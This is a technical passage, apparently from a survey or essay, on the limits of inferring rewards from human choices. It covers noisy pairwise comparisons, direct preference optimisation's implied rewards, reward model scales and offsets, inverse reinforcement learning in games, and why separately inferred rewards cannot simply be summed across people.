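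A noisy labeller's error rate depends on the size of the gap between the two rewards. With β = 0.1, the labeller prefers the win to the safe outcome 75% of the time if the win is worth 11, and 71% of the time if it is worth 9. About a thousand comparisons would usually tell these apart. With β = 1, the labeller errs about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is worth 11 and once in 8,100 if it is worth 9, so the two values can still be told apart in principle, but only with far more comparisons.

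Skalse and colleagues work out exactly what unlimited comparisons reveal about the reward in a Markov decision process. A trajectory is a complete path from a starting state, and a fragment is any finite piece of a path, including a piece with no steps. The table gives their results, ignoring the rewards of steps that can never occur.

| What the person compares | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
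| Fragments, with noise and a known β | Nothing |
| Trajectories, with noise and a known β | One constant added to every return |
| Fragments, without noise | Always the scale; in some environments, everything except the order and signs of the rewards for single steps |
| Trajectories, without noise | At least the scale and a constant; in some environments, more |
| Lotteries over trajectories, without noise | Exactly the scale and a constant |

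The result for noisy fragments depends on comparing one step with no steps. A fragment without steps has a return of 0 by definition, so if P is the chance of preferring the step, its reward is (1/β) log(P/(1 − P)). These comparisons can therefore distinguish rewards that demonstrations cannot. For example, potential shaping could change the reward for Ana's first stretch of ring road from −1.4 to 7.6 without affecting her driving. With β = 1, she would choose that stretch over no driving 20% of the time if its reward were −1.4 and 99.95% of the time if it were 7.6. Comparing a jam with a clear road would also show which one she prefers. Someone who only watches her drive cannot learn this because of S′-redistribution.

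Complete trajectories have no such zero, because every option has an unknown return. An unknown constant therefore remains, and potential shaping can spread it over the steps in many ways. There is only one because Skalse and colleagues allow comparisons between trajectories with different starting states. If we treat a prompt as a starting state, a chatbot's labellers compare only trajectories that start in the same state, so each prompt has its own constant. Adding an empty answer to the options would not determine that constant, because the empty answer's reward is whatever the labeller thinks of receiving no answer, and nothing in the data makes that 0.

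If β is unknown, noisy comparisons of trajectories leave the scale and a constant undetermined, exactly as lotteries do. Both provide information about relative sizes through probabilities. The experimenter chooses the probabilities in a lottery, but in noisy comparisons they come from the labeller's mistakes, so the inferred relative sizes depend on the assumed pattern of mistakes. Sun and colleagues discuss an older alternative, Thurstone's model, in which the noise is normal instead of logistic. A win rate of 99.9% implies a gap about seven times as large as a win rate of 73% does under the logistic model, but only about five times as large under the normal model. Skalse and colleagues warn that their results for noisy comparisons rely heavily on the exact form of the noise.

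### Direct preference optimisation

Developers who train a chatbot on a reward model usually penalise it for moving too far from a reference version of itself. Write κ for the weight of the penalty, π for the chatbot's probabilities and π₀ for those of the reference version. The best policy under this objective is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/κ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

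r(x, y) = κ log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + κ log Z(x).

Direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The method is practical because Z(x), a sum over every possible answer, is the same for both answers in a comparison and cancels. The reward implied by the trained chatbot, κ log(π/π₀), therefore lacks the term κ log Z(x), which varies from prompt to prompt.

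Rawat works through an example with κ = 0.5 in which the "prompt" is an engine's mileage and the two "answers" are keeping or replacing the engine.

| Mileage and action | True reward | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low, keep | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Low, replace | −0.50 | −1.26 |
| High, keep | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| High, replace | −0.50 | −0.40 |

The gap between keeping and replacing is 1.5 at low mileage and 0.7 at high mileage in both columns, so the implied rewards predict every comparison correctly. But the implied reward for keeping a high-mileage engine is slightly higher than for keeping a low-mileage one, while the true reward is far lower.

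The method also assumes that β is 1. If the labellers' true β is 2, the chatbot learns from rewards twice as large as the true ones, so it moves as far from the reference version as it would with the true rewards and half the penalty. The scale of the rewards therefore affects behaviour here even with only one person to please, although the developer can compensate by adjusting κ.

### If people judge by regret

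These results assume that people judge a fragment by the sum of its rewards. Knox and colleagues doubt this. In one fragment they describe, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the fragment ends before the crash. In another, a car escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. The first has the higher total reward because the scrape is penalised and the crash has not happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

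They propose that people judge by regret, the amount by which a fragment falls short of the best possible behaviour. Without discounting or chance, it is

regret = V\*(first state) − [sum of rewards + V\*(last state)],

where V\* is the value of a state if the agent acts optimally from then on. An optimal fragment has a regret of 0. When chance is involved, the full definition evaluates each decision by its expected result, so a good decision with an unlucky outcome still has no regret.

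Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret reveal which policies are optimal, even if the labeller makes no mistakes. Comparisons based on summed reward can fail to do so, as in the gamble above. They can also fail when the length of a task varies. Suppose a robot receives −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every step leaves all comparisons between fragments of equal length unchanged, but the robot now earns 1 per step and does best by never reaching the goal. (Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing fragments of different lengths.)

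Regret is less informative about the rewards themselves. Potential shaping leaves every fragment's regret unchanged, because the changes it makes to the values of the first and last states exactly offset its effect on the summed rewards. Comparison with an empty fragment no longer fixes a zero, since empty fragments and all optimal fragments have a regret of 0. The choices also stay the same if we double all rewards and halve β, so someone who wants to add up different people's rewards still doesn't know the scales.

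To test the two models, Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people who compared clips of a delivery van moving around a grid. Regret predicted the choices better than summed reward, and the rewards inferred with it led to better policies. The participants had learned the game's rewards beforehand, so the experiment shows how people apply known rewards, which may differ from how they judge an unfamiliar task. The two models make the same predictions when the compared fragments start in the same state, involve no chance and end the process, so the distinction disappears for a chatbot if each answer completes the task.

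### The scale of a trained reward model

The results so far assume that we know the win rate for each pair, which would require many choices between the same two answers. Sun and colleagues point out that in the data for reward models, each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so the model has to estimate win rates by generalising from similar answers.

Training minimises a loss that, for each comparison, equals −log σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's. A gap of 1 gives a loss of 0.31, a gap of 2 gives 0.13, and a gap of 10 gives 0.00005. If 73 of 100 labellers preferred the same answer, the other 27 would make the loss high at a large gap, and the total loss would be lowest at a gap of about 1. With one label per pair, a large neural network may be able to rank every training pair correctly, in which case statisticians call the data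 separable. Multiplying all the rewards by any number above 1 then lowers the loss, so no finite scale is best. The scale of the finished model's rewards therefore depends on when the developer stops training and on any penalty for large rewards.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports this drift in a related model that uses graded judgements and thresholds between the grades. Without a penalty, the rewards of chosen and rejected answers moved apart to extreme values during training. A penalty on the thresholds stopped this, and on evaluation data the chosen answers settled between about 0 and 2 and the rejected ones between about −1 and −2. The penalty partly determines the size of these rewards, so they do not measure how much the labellers cared.

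### The offsets of a trained reward model

The constants C(x) can change which answer wins when developers combine several reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied ensembles, groups of models whose combined score is meant to be more reliable than any single model's. A cautious way to combine the models is to take the lowest score each answer receives. Suppose one model gives two answers 11 and 10, while another gives them 0 and 2. The lowest scores are 0 and 2, so the second answer wins. If we add 20 to both of the second model's scores, which changes none of its predictions, the lowest scores become 11 and 10, and the first answer wins. Adding a constant to a model's scores doesn't change which answer has the higher average, but rescaling them can. The second answer has the higher average with the original scores, but the first answer does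 if we triple the first model's scores.

Eisenstein and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by adding a small penalty on the square of the two rewards' sum, which pulls the average reward of each compared pair towards 0. This makes the models' offsets compatible, but only by convention, since a pair of excellent answers and a pair of terrible ones both end up centred on 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a simpler form of centring, which subtracts a running mean from the rewards. Subtracting the same number for every prompt leaves the differences between prompts unchanged.

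The models can also rank answers differently. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds. On new data similar to the training data, accuracy was almost the same across the models for each task and size, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But in the two tasks that used human comparisons, two models that differed in their initial training disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. All 16 answers were to the same prompt, so offsets and positive changes of scale can't explain the disagreement.

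More recent work measures how offsets affect the use of reward models across prompts. *PerSPL* (2026) finds that centring each pair has little effect by itself on accuracy within pairs, but changes further training on unpaired answers from harmful to helpful. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) examined six reward models, three trained on pairs and three on ratings. Differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores, whereas human ratings of the same data showed essentially no variation between prompts.

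The offsets can carry information about the quality of answers, so removing them can make selection worse. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on a dataset in which human ratings varied between prompts. They used each of six models to select the top 30% of answers from the whole pool, first by raw score and then after subtracting an estimate of each prompt's average score. The answers selected by raw score had a mean helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting the averages lowered the mean helpfulness for every model, by 0.07 to 0.33, although it did not change the order of answers within any prompt.

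The offsets of models trained on pairs therefore contain useful information that the Bradley–Terry loss did not require them to learn. This is plausibly because the network applies the same features to every prompt, so features that distinguish good from bad answers to one prompt also help compare answers across prompts. This transfer is not guaranteed, and explicit training on levels works better. Among otherwise identical models, those trained with information about each prompt's average rating selected better answers from the pool, even though those trained without it were slightly more accurate within prompts.

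### When the order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward gives the same answer the highest score, so it works equally well for picking the best of several generated answers. Developers therefore do not need the Bradley–Terry model and can instead train an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer won its comparison, then use the classifier's score as the reward.

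The argument is sound for picking a single best answer, but many uses also require the sizes of the gaps. The gamble above requires them because the correct order of outcomes doesn't show whether a risk is worth taking. Training with a penalty also depends on them. If the reference chatbot gives two answers equally often and κ = 1, the trained chatbot gives the better answer 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 88% of the time when it is 2. Selecting answers from a pool of many prompts requires only an order, but that order must rank answers to different prompts against each other, which comparisons within prompts don't do.

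Knowing how each person ranks the options is also not enough to add up their rewards. In the car that Ana and Ben share, the ring road has the highest total, 1.2, when both passengers' values run from 0 to 1. If a reward model estimates Ben's value for the ring road as 0.1 instead of 0.6, it still ranks his three routes correctly and would always pick his favourite. But the ring road's total falls to 0.7 while the other two routes stay at 1, so the model ranks the pair's best route last.

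## Rewards inferred from agents who affect one another

So far, Ana's rewards have depended on roads and traffic that do not react to her, but drivers on a busy road affect one another. In game theory, a game is a situation in which each player's reward, or payoff, depends on everyone's actions. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could gain by changing only their own action. Equilibrium play shows how each player responds to the others, but not how much a player likes or dislikes what the others do. That missing information can reverse the ranking of outcomes by total reward, even if the observer knows the scale of every player's rewards.

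### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose Ana and Ben now travel separately. Each can take the bus, which we will call cooperating, or drive, which is defecting. If both cooperate, the roads are clear and each gets a reward of 3. If both defect, they sit in traffic and each gets 1. If only one defects, that person gets 5 and the other gets 0. This game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Ana gains by defecting whatever Ben does, because she gets 5 instead of 3 if he cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if he defects. The same is true of Ben, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect, although both would be better off if both cooperated.

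Now suppose that anyone who drives also picks up the other person's shopping, which is worth 4 to the other person. This adds 4 to Ana's payoff whenever Ben defects, and 4 to Ben's whenever Ana does.

| Ana, Ben | Payoffs | Total | Payoffs with shopping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | **6** | 3, 3 | 6 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | 5 | 4, 5 | 9 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 5 | 5, 4 | 9 |
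| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 2 | 5, 5 | **10** |

Ana still gains 2 by defecting if Ben cooperates (5 instead of 3) and 1 if he defects (5 instead of 4). Both people therefore defect with or without the shopping, but the shopping changes mutual defection from the outcome with the lowest total to the one with the highest. If the shopping is worth c instead of 4, the total is 6 when both cooperate, 5 + c when one defects and 2 + 2c when both do. Ana and Ben both defect for every c, but the total is highest with mutual cooperation for c below 1, with a single defector for c between 1 and 3, and with mutual defection for c above 3.

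Unknown scales alone could not cause this reversal. Without the shopping, both people prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so cooperation has a higher total than defection whatever positive numbers we multiply their payoffs by. The shopping changes each person's own ranking of the outcomes. Banning driving would make both people better off without the shopping and worse off with it, and their behaviour doesn't show which case is real.

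Noise in the players' choices does not help here, although it revealed more about a single demonstrator. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player follows the exponential rule from the earlier sections, using the payoffs expected from each action given how often the others take each of theirs. With β = 1, Ana and Ben each defect about 77% of the time. The shopping adds 0.77 × 4, or about 3.1, to Ana's expected payoff whichever action she takes, so it does not affect her choice probabilities.

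Ben's choice may please Ana, but it does not depend on what she does. A planner who decides for both of them needs to know how much Ben's choice matters to Ana, because the planner controls it.

### Strategic and non-strategic payoffs

*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) shows that adding any function of the other players' actions to a player's payoff doesn't change how that player's own actions compare. Nash equilibria, including those in which players randomise, depend only on these comparisons, so they stay the same.

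We separate this freedom from the rest of the game by fixing what the others do and averaging a player's payoff over the player's own actions. The average is the non-strategic part, and what remains is the strategic part. When Ben cooperates, Ana's payoffs of 3 and 5 average 4, which leaves −1 for cooperating and +1 for defecting. When he defects, her payoffs of 0 and 1 average 0.5, which leaves −0.5 and +0.5. With the shopping, the averages are 4 and 4.5, but the remainders are the same. The non-strategic part was 3.5 higher when Ben cooperated, and with the shopping it is 0.5 higher when he defects.

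Candogan and colleagues further split the strategic part into a potential component and a harmonic component. In the potential component, when one player switches actions, that player's payoff changes by as much as φ, a single function of everyone's actions. (This is not the potential used in potential shaping.) The harmonic component contains incentives that cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the loser always wants to switch. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no harmonic component. Its φ is 0 if both cooperate, 2 if one defects and 3 if both do.

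A game with two players and two actions each has eight payoffs, so its payoffs form an eight-dimensional space. The potential component accounts for three dimensions, the harmonic component for one and the non-strategic component for four. The non-strategic component, which is half of the total, has no effect on equilibrium play. If every player has h actions, its share of the dimensions is 1/h for any number of players.

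An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody. Candogan and colleagues prove that if a game has at least one equilibrium in which nobody randomises, changing only the non-strategic part can make all such equilibria, and no other outcomes, Pareto optimal. The shopping has this effect, since it makes mutual defection the only Pareto-optimal outcome. Watching players before they reach an equilibrium may not reveal the non-strategic part either. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) studies a trial-and-error learning process that the non-strategic part does not affect.

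### The rewards that fit observed play

An observer who sees only one equilibrium may not learn the strategic part either. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) studies the feasible reward set, which contains every combination of reward functions that would make the observed behaviour an equilibrium. One example is the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. If both hunt stag, the observer learns that neither would gain by switching to hare while the other hunts stag, but learns nothing about the payoffs a hunter would get if the other hunted hare.

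In the usual stag hunt, both hunting hare is a second equilibrium. But the feasible set also contains a game in which each hunter gets 2 if both hunt stag, 0 if they hunt different animals and −1 if both hunt hare. In that game, hunting stag is better whatever the other hunter does, so the second equilibrium disappears. Someone who used these payoffs to predict how a hunter in the usual game responds to a partner who hunts hare would wrongly predict stag.

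Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, ask how many observed actions it takes to estimate the whole set of payoffs that fit the players' behaviour. As with a single demonstrator, payoffs of zero always fit, so more observations make the estimate of the set more accurate without narrowing it to a single game. If the players are in an exact equilibrium, even estimating the set can be impossible, because no fixed number of observations can reliably distinguish an action that a player never uses from one that the player uses very rarely. An unused action may be much worse than the ones the player uses, but a rarely used action must be exactly as good as the others in use. Barbara and colleagues therefore assume either that players use each of their chosen actions with some minimum probability or that they are only approximately in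 equilibrium.

Players in a quantal response equilibrium use every action, so their frequencies are more informative. In a game with a single round, Freihaut and Ramponi's formula for Ana's rewards becomes

Σ_b ν(b)R(a, b) = (1/β) log μ(a) + constant,

where μ(a) is how often Ana takes action a and ν(b) is how often Ben takes action b. The left-hand side is Ana's reward for a, averaged over what Ben does. If he defects half the time, her average gain from defecting is 1.5. This fits the true gains of 2 when he cooperates and 1 when he defects, but also gains of 3 and 0. If we also observe her when he defects only 20% of the time, the average is 1.8, which fits 2 and 1 but not 3 and 0.

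Freihaut and Ramponi give an example in which two hunters have the same payoffs but different amounts of noise in their choices. Each gets 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare and 0 if they split up. The first hunter, with β = 0.5, chooses stag 78% of the time, and the second, with β = 1, does so 89% of the time. An observer who knows both values of β, and that the payoffs are the same, can solve two equations to find that stag is better by 3 when the other hunts stag, and hare is better by about 1 when the other hunts hare. These differences fully describe the strategic part of the payoffs, but the four payoffs themselves remain unknown. Adding 5 to each hunter's payoff whenever the other hunts hare would fit the choices equally well, but would raise the total for both hunting hare from 2 to 12, above the 6 for both hunting stag.

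An observer who is also a player can create the necessary variation. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) considers a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds with some noise. It proves that in some games no single leader policy reveals enough about the follower for the leader to choose well afterwards, even with unlimited observations. Its algorithm instead selects a series of leader policies that will draw informative responses from the follower. After an initial phase, the leader's loss from imperfect knowledge shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of further observations. No algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

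Bergerault and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulation in which rangers plan patrols and poachers respond. It roughly matched or beat the alternatives, even though some of them observed an equilibrium computed in advance. The rangers only need to predict where poachers will go under each plan. Even perfect predictions would not show how much better off the poachers are under one plan than another, because adding an amount that depends only on the rangers' plan to the poachers' payoff would not change how they respond to any plan.

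### Assuming a shared reward or a particular equilibrium

One way to fill this gap is to assume that all the players have the same reward function. Ana's incentives then compare outcomes that differ only in her action, Ben's compare outcomes that differ only in his, and together these comparisons connect all four outcomes. If the scale is known, they determine the shared reward up to a constant.

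The result for the Prisoner's Dilemma is φ, with values of 0, 2, 2 and 3. Candogan and colleagues restate an earlier theorem that a game with no harmonic component has the same equilibria as a game in which every player's payoff is φ. The assumption therefore fits Ana and Ben's incentives perfectly, but it also implies that mutual defection is best for them, which is false without the shopping. Only a game with a harmonic component would produce incentives that are inconsistent with a shared reward.

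The opposite assumption is that the game is zero-sum, so one player gains what the other loses. Freihaut and Ramponi show that noisy play then determines the rewards up to a constant, if each reward is the sum of a term for one player's action and a term for the other's. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives a condition under which zero-sum games with several steps have a unique reward function. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) also infers the amount of noise, but assumes the overall size of the reward parameters. These results don't help to choose an outcome by its total reward, because that total is always zero in a zero-sum game.

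A zero-sum game cannot explain Ana and Ben's incentives, although a shared reward can. Suppose both are cooperating. If Ana defects first, she gains 2. Ben then gains 1 by defecting, which in a zero-sum game means Ana loses 1, so she ends up 1 ahead. If Ben defects first, the same reasoning leaves her 1 behind. Both orders end in mutual defection, so her total change should be the same. *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (2016) develops a practical test for such assumptions, using play observed under small changes in payoffs. The method does not require knowing how players choose among several equilibria.

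Inferences about rewards also depend on assumptions about how players reach their choices. *Discerning Solution Concepts* (2019) gives an example in which very different theories of play predict the same behaviour but support different policies. Assuming noisy rather than exact equilibrium can reveal more of the strategic part, as in the stag hunt, but the non-strategic part doesn't affect the predictions of either theory. It might affect the predictions of a theory about which equilibrium players select. If hunters always settle on the equilibrium that both prefer, seeing them hunt stag when hunting hare is also an equilibrium shows that they prefer the stag equilibrium. This inference is only as reliable as that assumption, and it can't be made in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has only one equilibrium.

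### Choices over what others do

The missing information can come from choices in which Ana affects what Ben does. The most direct way to get it is to ask her to compare complete outcomes. If β = 1, she would choose mutual cooperation over mutual defection 88% of the time without the shopping and 12% of the time with it.

Repeated interaction can provide similar evidence. Suppose Ben cooperates today, and if Ana cooperates too, the chance that he cooperates tomorrow rises from 20% to 80%. Cooperating lowers her payoff today by 2, and she plans to defect tomorrow either way. Without the shopping, she gets 5 tomorrow if Ben cooperates and 1 if he defects. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating today therefore gives her an expected gain of 0.9 × 0.6 × (5 − 1) = 2.16, which is more than 2, so she cooperates. With the shopping, she gets 5 tomorrow whatever Ben does, so she defects today.

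*What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) analyses this kind of evidence for firms that repeatedly decide whether to enter a market. A payoff that does not vary with a firm's own action can affect its behaviour only through the value of future states. With M states and B possible combinations of rivals' actions, an observer can recover unrestricted payoffs up to a constant only by seeing the firm face at least (MB − 1)/(M − 1) different rival policies, rounded up, and at least two sets of transition probabilities. The firm's payoffs must stay the same throughout, and the observer must know the discount factor and the distribution of the noise, which sets the scale of the payoffs.

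The minimum is three policies with two states and one rival who either enters or stays out. It rises to 33 with five such rivals and 32 states, or to 7 if the rivals' effects add together. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses a related source of variation for agents who also care about one another's rewards. If the observer knows how much they care, it can infer the agents' own rewards up to a constant by seeing each agent in two sufficiently different groups.

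The policies must also differ by enough to measure. Liu and Lin show that if the differences between rival policies become ten times smaller, the observer needs about 100 times as much data to measure the effect of a single rival equally well, and about 10,000 times as much for an effect that depends on two rivals jointly. In their example of American and Southwest Airlines, Southwest was active in 95.4% of the 2,204 combinations of route and quarter, which left few chances to see how American behaves without it. Even for the best-measured payoff difference that depended on the rival, the range of plausible values was 52.7 units wide on the log-odds scale, while the observed behaviour spanned only 8.9. Narrowing the first range to match the second would take about 35 times as much information.

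## Why the sum of separately inferred rewards is undefined

Suppose a designer has unlimited data, the right model of how each person chooses, and each person's reward function up to a positive affine transformation. The welfare sum is still undefined, because each function has its own unknown scale and nothing in the data connects one person's scale to another's.

### The invariance argument

1. Multiplying one person's rewards by a positive number leaves that person's data exactly as likely as before. If the person's choices are noisy, we also divide their choice precision β by the same number, so that the product of β and the rewards stays the same.
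2. When the designer studies people separately, the full dataset is just a list of each person's data. It is therefore as likely under the reward functions R₁, …, Rₙ as under a₁R₁, …, aₙRₙ, for any positive numbers a₁, …, aₙ.
3. Nothing the designer computes from the dataset can therefore show which of these sets of functions is the true one.
4. When people disagree, different sets can give different policies the highest total. No calculation on the dataset alone can then find the policy with the highest true total.

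The third step also applies to calculations that compare people. The designer may find that Ben's choices are more consistent than Ana's, but this could be because Ben has stronger preferences or because he makes fewer mistakes.

Letting people make choices that affect one another doesn't solve the problem either. If Ana accepts a slower route for Ben's sake, she reveals how much his comfort matters to her. That is another fact about Ana's reward function, and Ben might judge the same sacrifice differently.

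The data still rule out some policies as maximisers of the total. If one policy is better than another for someone and worse for nobody, it has a higher total however we scale each person's rewards. Only policies on the Pareto frontier, where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off, can therefore have the highest total. Write Jᵢ(π) for person i's expected return under policy π. If π maximises w₁J₁ + … + wₙJₙ for some positive weights, we can multiply each person's rewards by that person's weight. The rescaled rewards fit the data equally well, and π now has the highest total.

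In a finite Markov decision process where policies may randomise, every policy on the frontier has the highest total reward for some choice of scales, so we can use the data only to narrow the answer to the frontier. If the designer has to pick from a short list without randomising, there can be options on the frontier that don't have the highest total for any choice of scales. For example, suppose roadworks close the ring road that was Ana and Ben's compromise. The remaining routes are the motorway, worth 1 to Ana and 0 to Ben, the river road, worth 0 to Ana and 1 to Ben, and a bypass worth 0.45 to each. The bypass is on the frontier because neither of the other routes is better for both passengers. But if we multiply Ben's values by k, the motorway totals 1, the river road totals k, and the bypass totals 0.45 + 0.45k, which is always less than the larger of 1 and k.

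### Which ambiguities cancel

The scale is one of several things that the data leave open. Some of the others disappear when we add people's rewards.

| Unknown part of each person's reward | Can it change which policy has the highest total? |
|---|---|
| Constant added to the return | Only if the policy affects who is included in the total |
| Constant added to every step | Only if the policy affects how long the rewards continue, or who is included |
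| Potential shaping | Only if people's discount factors differ from the planner's |
| S′-redistribution | Only if the shared policy runs in a different environment from the one in the data |
| Payoff that depends only on what others do | Yes, if the planner also controls the others |
| Scale | Yes |

As in the shared car, a constant added to Ben's return cancels, but one added to the reward at each step may not, because it favours policies under which the rewards continue for longer.

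Offsets also matter when the policy changes who is included. Suppose a shared taxi counts only the rewards of people on board, and picking up Carla would lower the other passengers' total reward by 0.2. If Carla's reward for the ride is 0.5, picking her up raises the total. Subtracting 1 from all her rewards leaves her preferences between rides unchanged, but her reward for this ride becomes −0.5, so the taxi leaves her behind. The designer could avoid this by always counting Carla and asking how she values staying at home, but no such comparison is available for people who will exist only under some policies.

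Other objectives have different ambiguities. If the designer maximises the product of Ana's and Ben's values, the choice depends on Ben's offset but not his scale, because doubling his values doubles every product. When both people's values run from 0 to 1, the ring road has a product of 0.36 and the other two routes have 0. Adding 2 to Ben's values changes the products to 2 for the motorway, 1.56 for the ring road and 0 for the river road, so the choice moves from the ring road to the motorway. The egalitarian criterion depends on both scales and offsets.

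Potential shaping cancels only if the shaping and the return use the same discount factor. Let γᵢ be person i's discount factor and γ the planner's. Shaping person i's rewards changes the planner's total by

Σₜ γᵗ[γᵢΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)].

Replacing γᵢ with γ + (γᵢ − γ) splits this into two parts:

Σₜ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] + (γᵢ − γ) Σₜ γᵗΦ(sₜ₊₁).

The first part equals −Φ(s₀), as before, so it is the same for every policy with the same starting state. The second part depends on the states the policy visits, and it is zero for every potential only if γᵢ = γ.

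This leftover can change the best route even with a single passenger. Suppose Ana's discount factor is 0.9 and the planner's is 0.8. Under the planner's discount factor, her true rewards give returns of −3.00 for the motorway and −3.24 for the ring road. Her rewards would explain her driving equally well if we shaped them with a potential of 10 halfway along the ring road. The ring road's return would then rise by (0.9 − 0.8) × 10 = 1 to −2.24, and the planner would choose it over the motorway. The planner could avoid the leftover by discounting each person's rewards at that person's own rate. However, the more patient person's rewards would then count for relatively more as time passed, so the best action in a given state could depend on the date.

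No such condition makes the scale cancel out. Doubling Ben's rewards has the same effect on the total as adding a second passenger with the same tastes as Ben. The policy with the highest total may stay the same under some changes of scale, and if everyone has the same favourite policy, that policy has the highest total at every scale.

### Weights fitted to the group's own choices

The scale would matter less if the designer could observe choices that the group had made together. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the same arithmetic to add up one agent's values instead of several people's rewards. They learn a separate reward function for each value, such as efficiency or sustainability, and then fit weights to the agent's behaviour. If the numbers for sustainability are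 ten times too large, a weight ten times smaller predicts the same behaviour.

In an example from Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, a route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. An agent with weights of 2 and 1 prefers the highway, whose weighted total is −5.4 against −5.6 for the city route. If we double the efficiency scores and keep the weights, the city route scores higher, at −9.2 against −9.6. Halving the weight on efficiency restores the original preference. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that such weights need careful interpretation because they depend on the units. They also prove that replacing the true reward functions with learned ones is safe for every set of weights if the two differ only by added constants and a single scale factor shared by all the values.

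An agent's choices may not determine how much weight it gives each objective. In a simulation based on Shanghai's road network, the fitted weights reproduced the agents' routes. But for an agent with weights of 0 on sustainability, 0.33 on comfort and 0.67 on efficiency, the fitted weights were 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Fuel use and travel time tend to rise and fall together, so different weights can explain the same routes.

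If Ana and Ben regularly choose the ring road together by maximising a weighted sum of their rewards, we can infer that Ben's weight times his scale is between 2/3 and 1.5 times Ana's weight times her scale. A designer could use this range to predict their next joint choice. But the range would also reflect who usually wins their arguments, and we can't tell from it whether that is fair. If a group has never made a joint decision, there are no choices from which to infer such a range.

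### What each kind of comparability permits

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective one, classifies rules by the comparisons between people that they require. Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, bring together results from Sen, from d'Aspremont and Gevers, and from Roberts, and apply them to systems such as traffic and irrigation. The rules must satisfy two conditions:

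- Pareto: if everyone prefers x to y, society does too.
- Independence: society's ranking of x and y depends only on people's numbers for x and y.

Each class of comparability allows certain changes to people's numbers and requires that these changes leave society's ranking the same. The table gives the results in terms of rewards, but Shilov and colleagues use costs.

| Comparability | Changes that must not affect the ranking | What we can compare across people | Rule |
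|---|---|---|---|
| None | A separate scale and offset for each person | Nothing | Dictatorship |
| Units | One common scale, separate offsets | Gains and losses | Weighted sum |
| Levels | One common increasing transformation | Who is worse off | Reward of the worst-off person, given a mild equity condition |
| Full | One common scale and offset | Gains, losses and levels | Average plus an adjustment for inequality |

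Separately inferred rewards belong in the first row, but adding them requires the second. A rule that always follows Ana's preferences is possible in the first row, because it satisfies Pareto and independence and isn't affected by rescaling anyone's numbers. Shilov and colleagues' claim that no rule exists there therefore needs a further condition, that no one person may be a dictator. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, includes this condition when stating Sen's 1970 result. That result extends Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which concerns rules based only on how people rank the options.

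Mongin also proves a version of the impossibility for people who satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, using a slightly stronger Pareto condition. A rule that ignores each person's scale and offset must also ignore a common change of scale, so the result for comparable units applies and the rule must follow a weighted sum, except perhaps in breaking ties. If Ana and Ben both have positive weights, we can find two options that they rank in opposite orders and that the sum ranks as Ana does. Multiplying Ben's numbers by a large enough factor makes the sum agree with Ben instead. But the rule must ignore that multiplication, so only one person can have a positive weight. The impossibility therefore remains even if we learn from lotteries that the ring road is worth exactly 0.6 to Ana.

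Designers can also escape it by relaxing independence. If a rule may refer to a fixed benchmark outcome, it can maximise the product of people's gains over that benchmark. Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026), in *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*, use two reference points to decide how much to restrict households' solar panels when the grid is overloaded, without assuming that a kilowatt of exported power matters equally to every household. These rules replace the sum with another objective, so they provide no way to calculate the sum.

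Even with comparable units, the sum is still weighted. A further condition, anonymity, makes the weights equal by requiring that society's ranking stay the same when people's numbers are swapped. Mongin credits d'Aspremont and Gevers with this characterisation of classical utilitarianism. Anonymity treats Ana and Ben equally only if their numbers are already in a common unit when we swap them.

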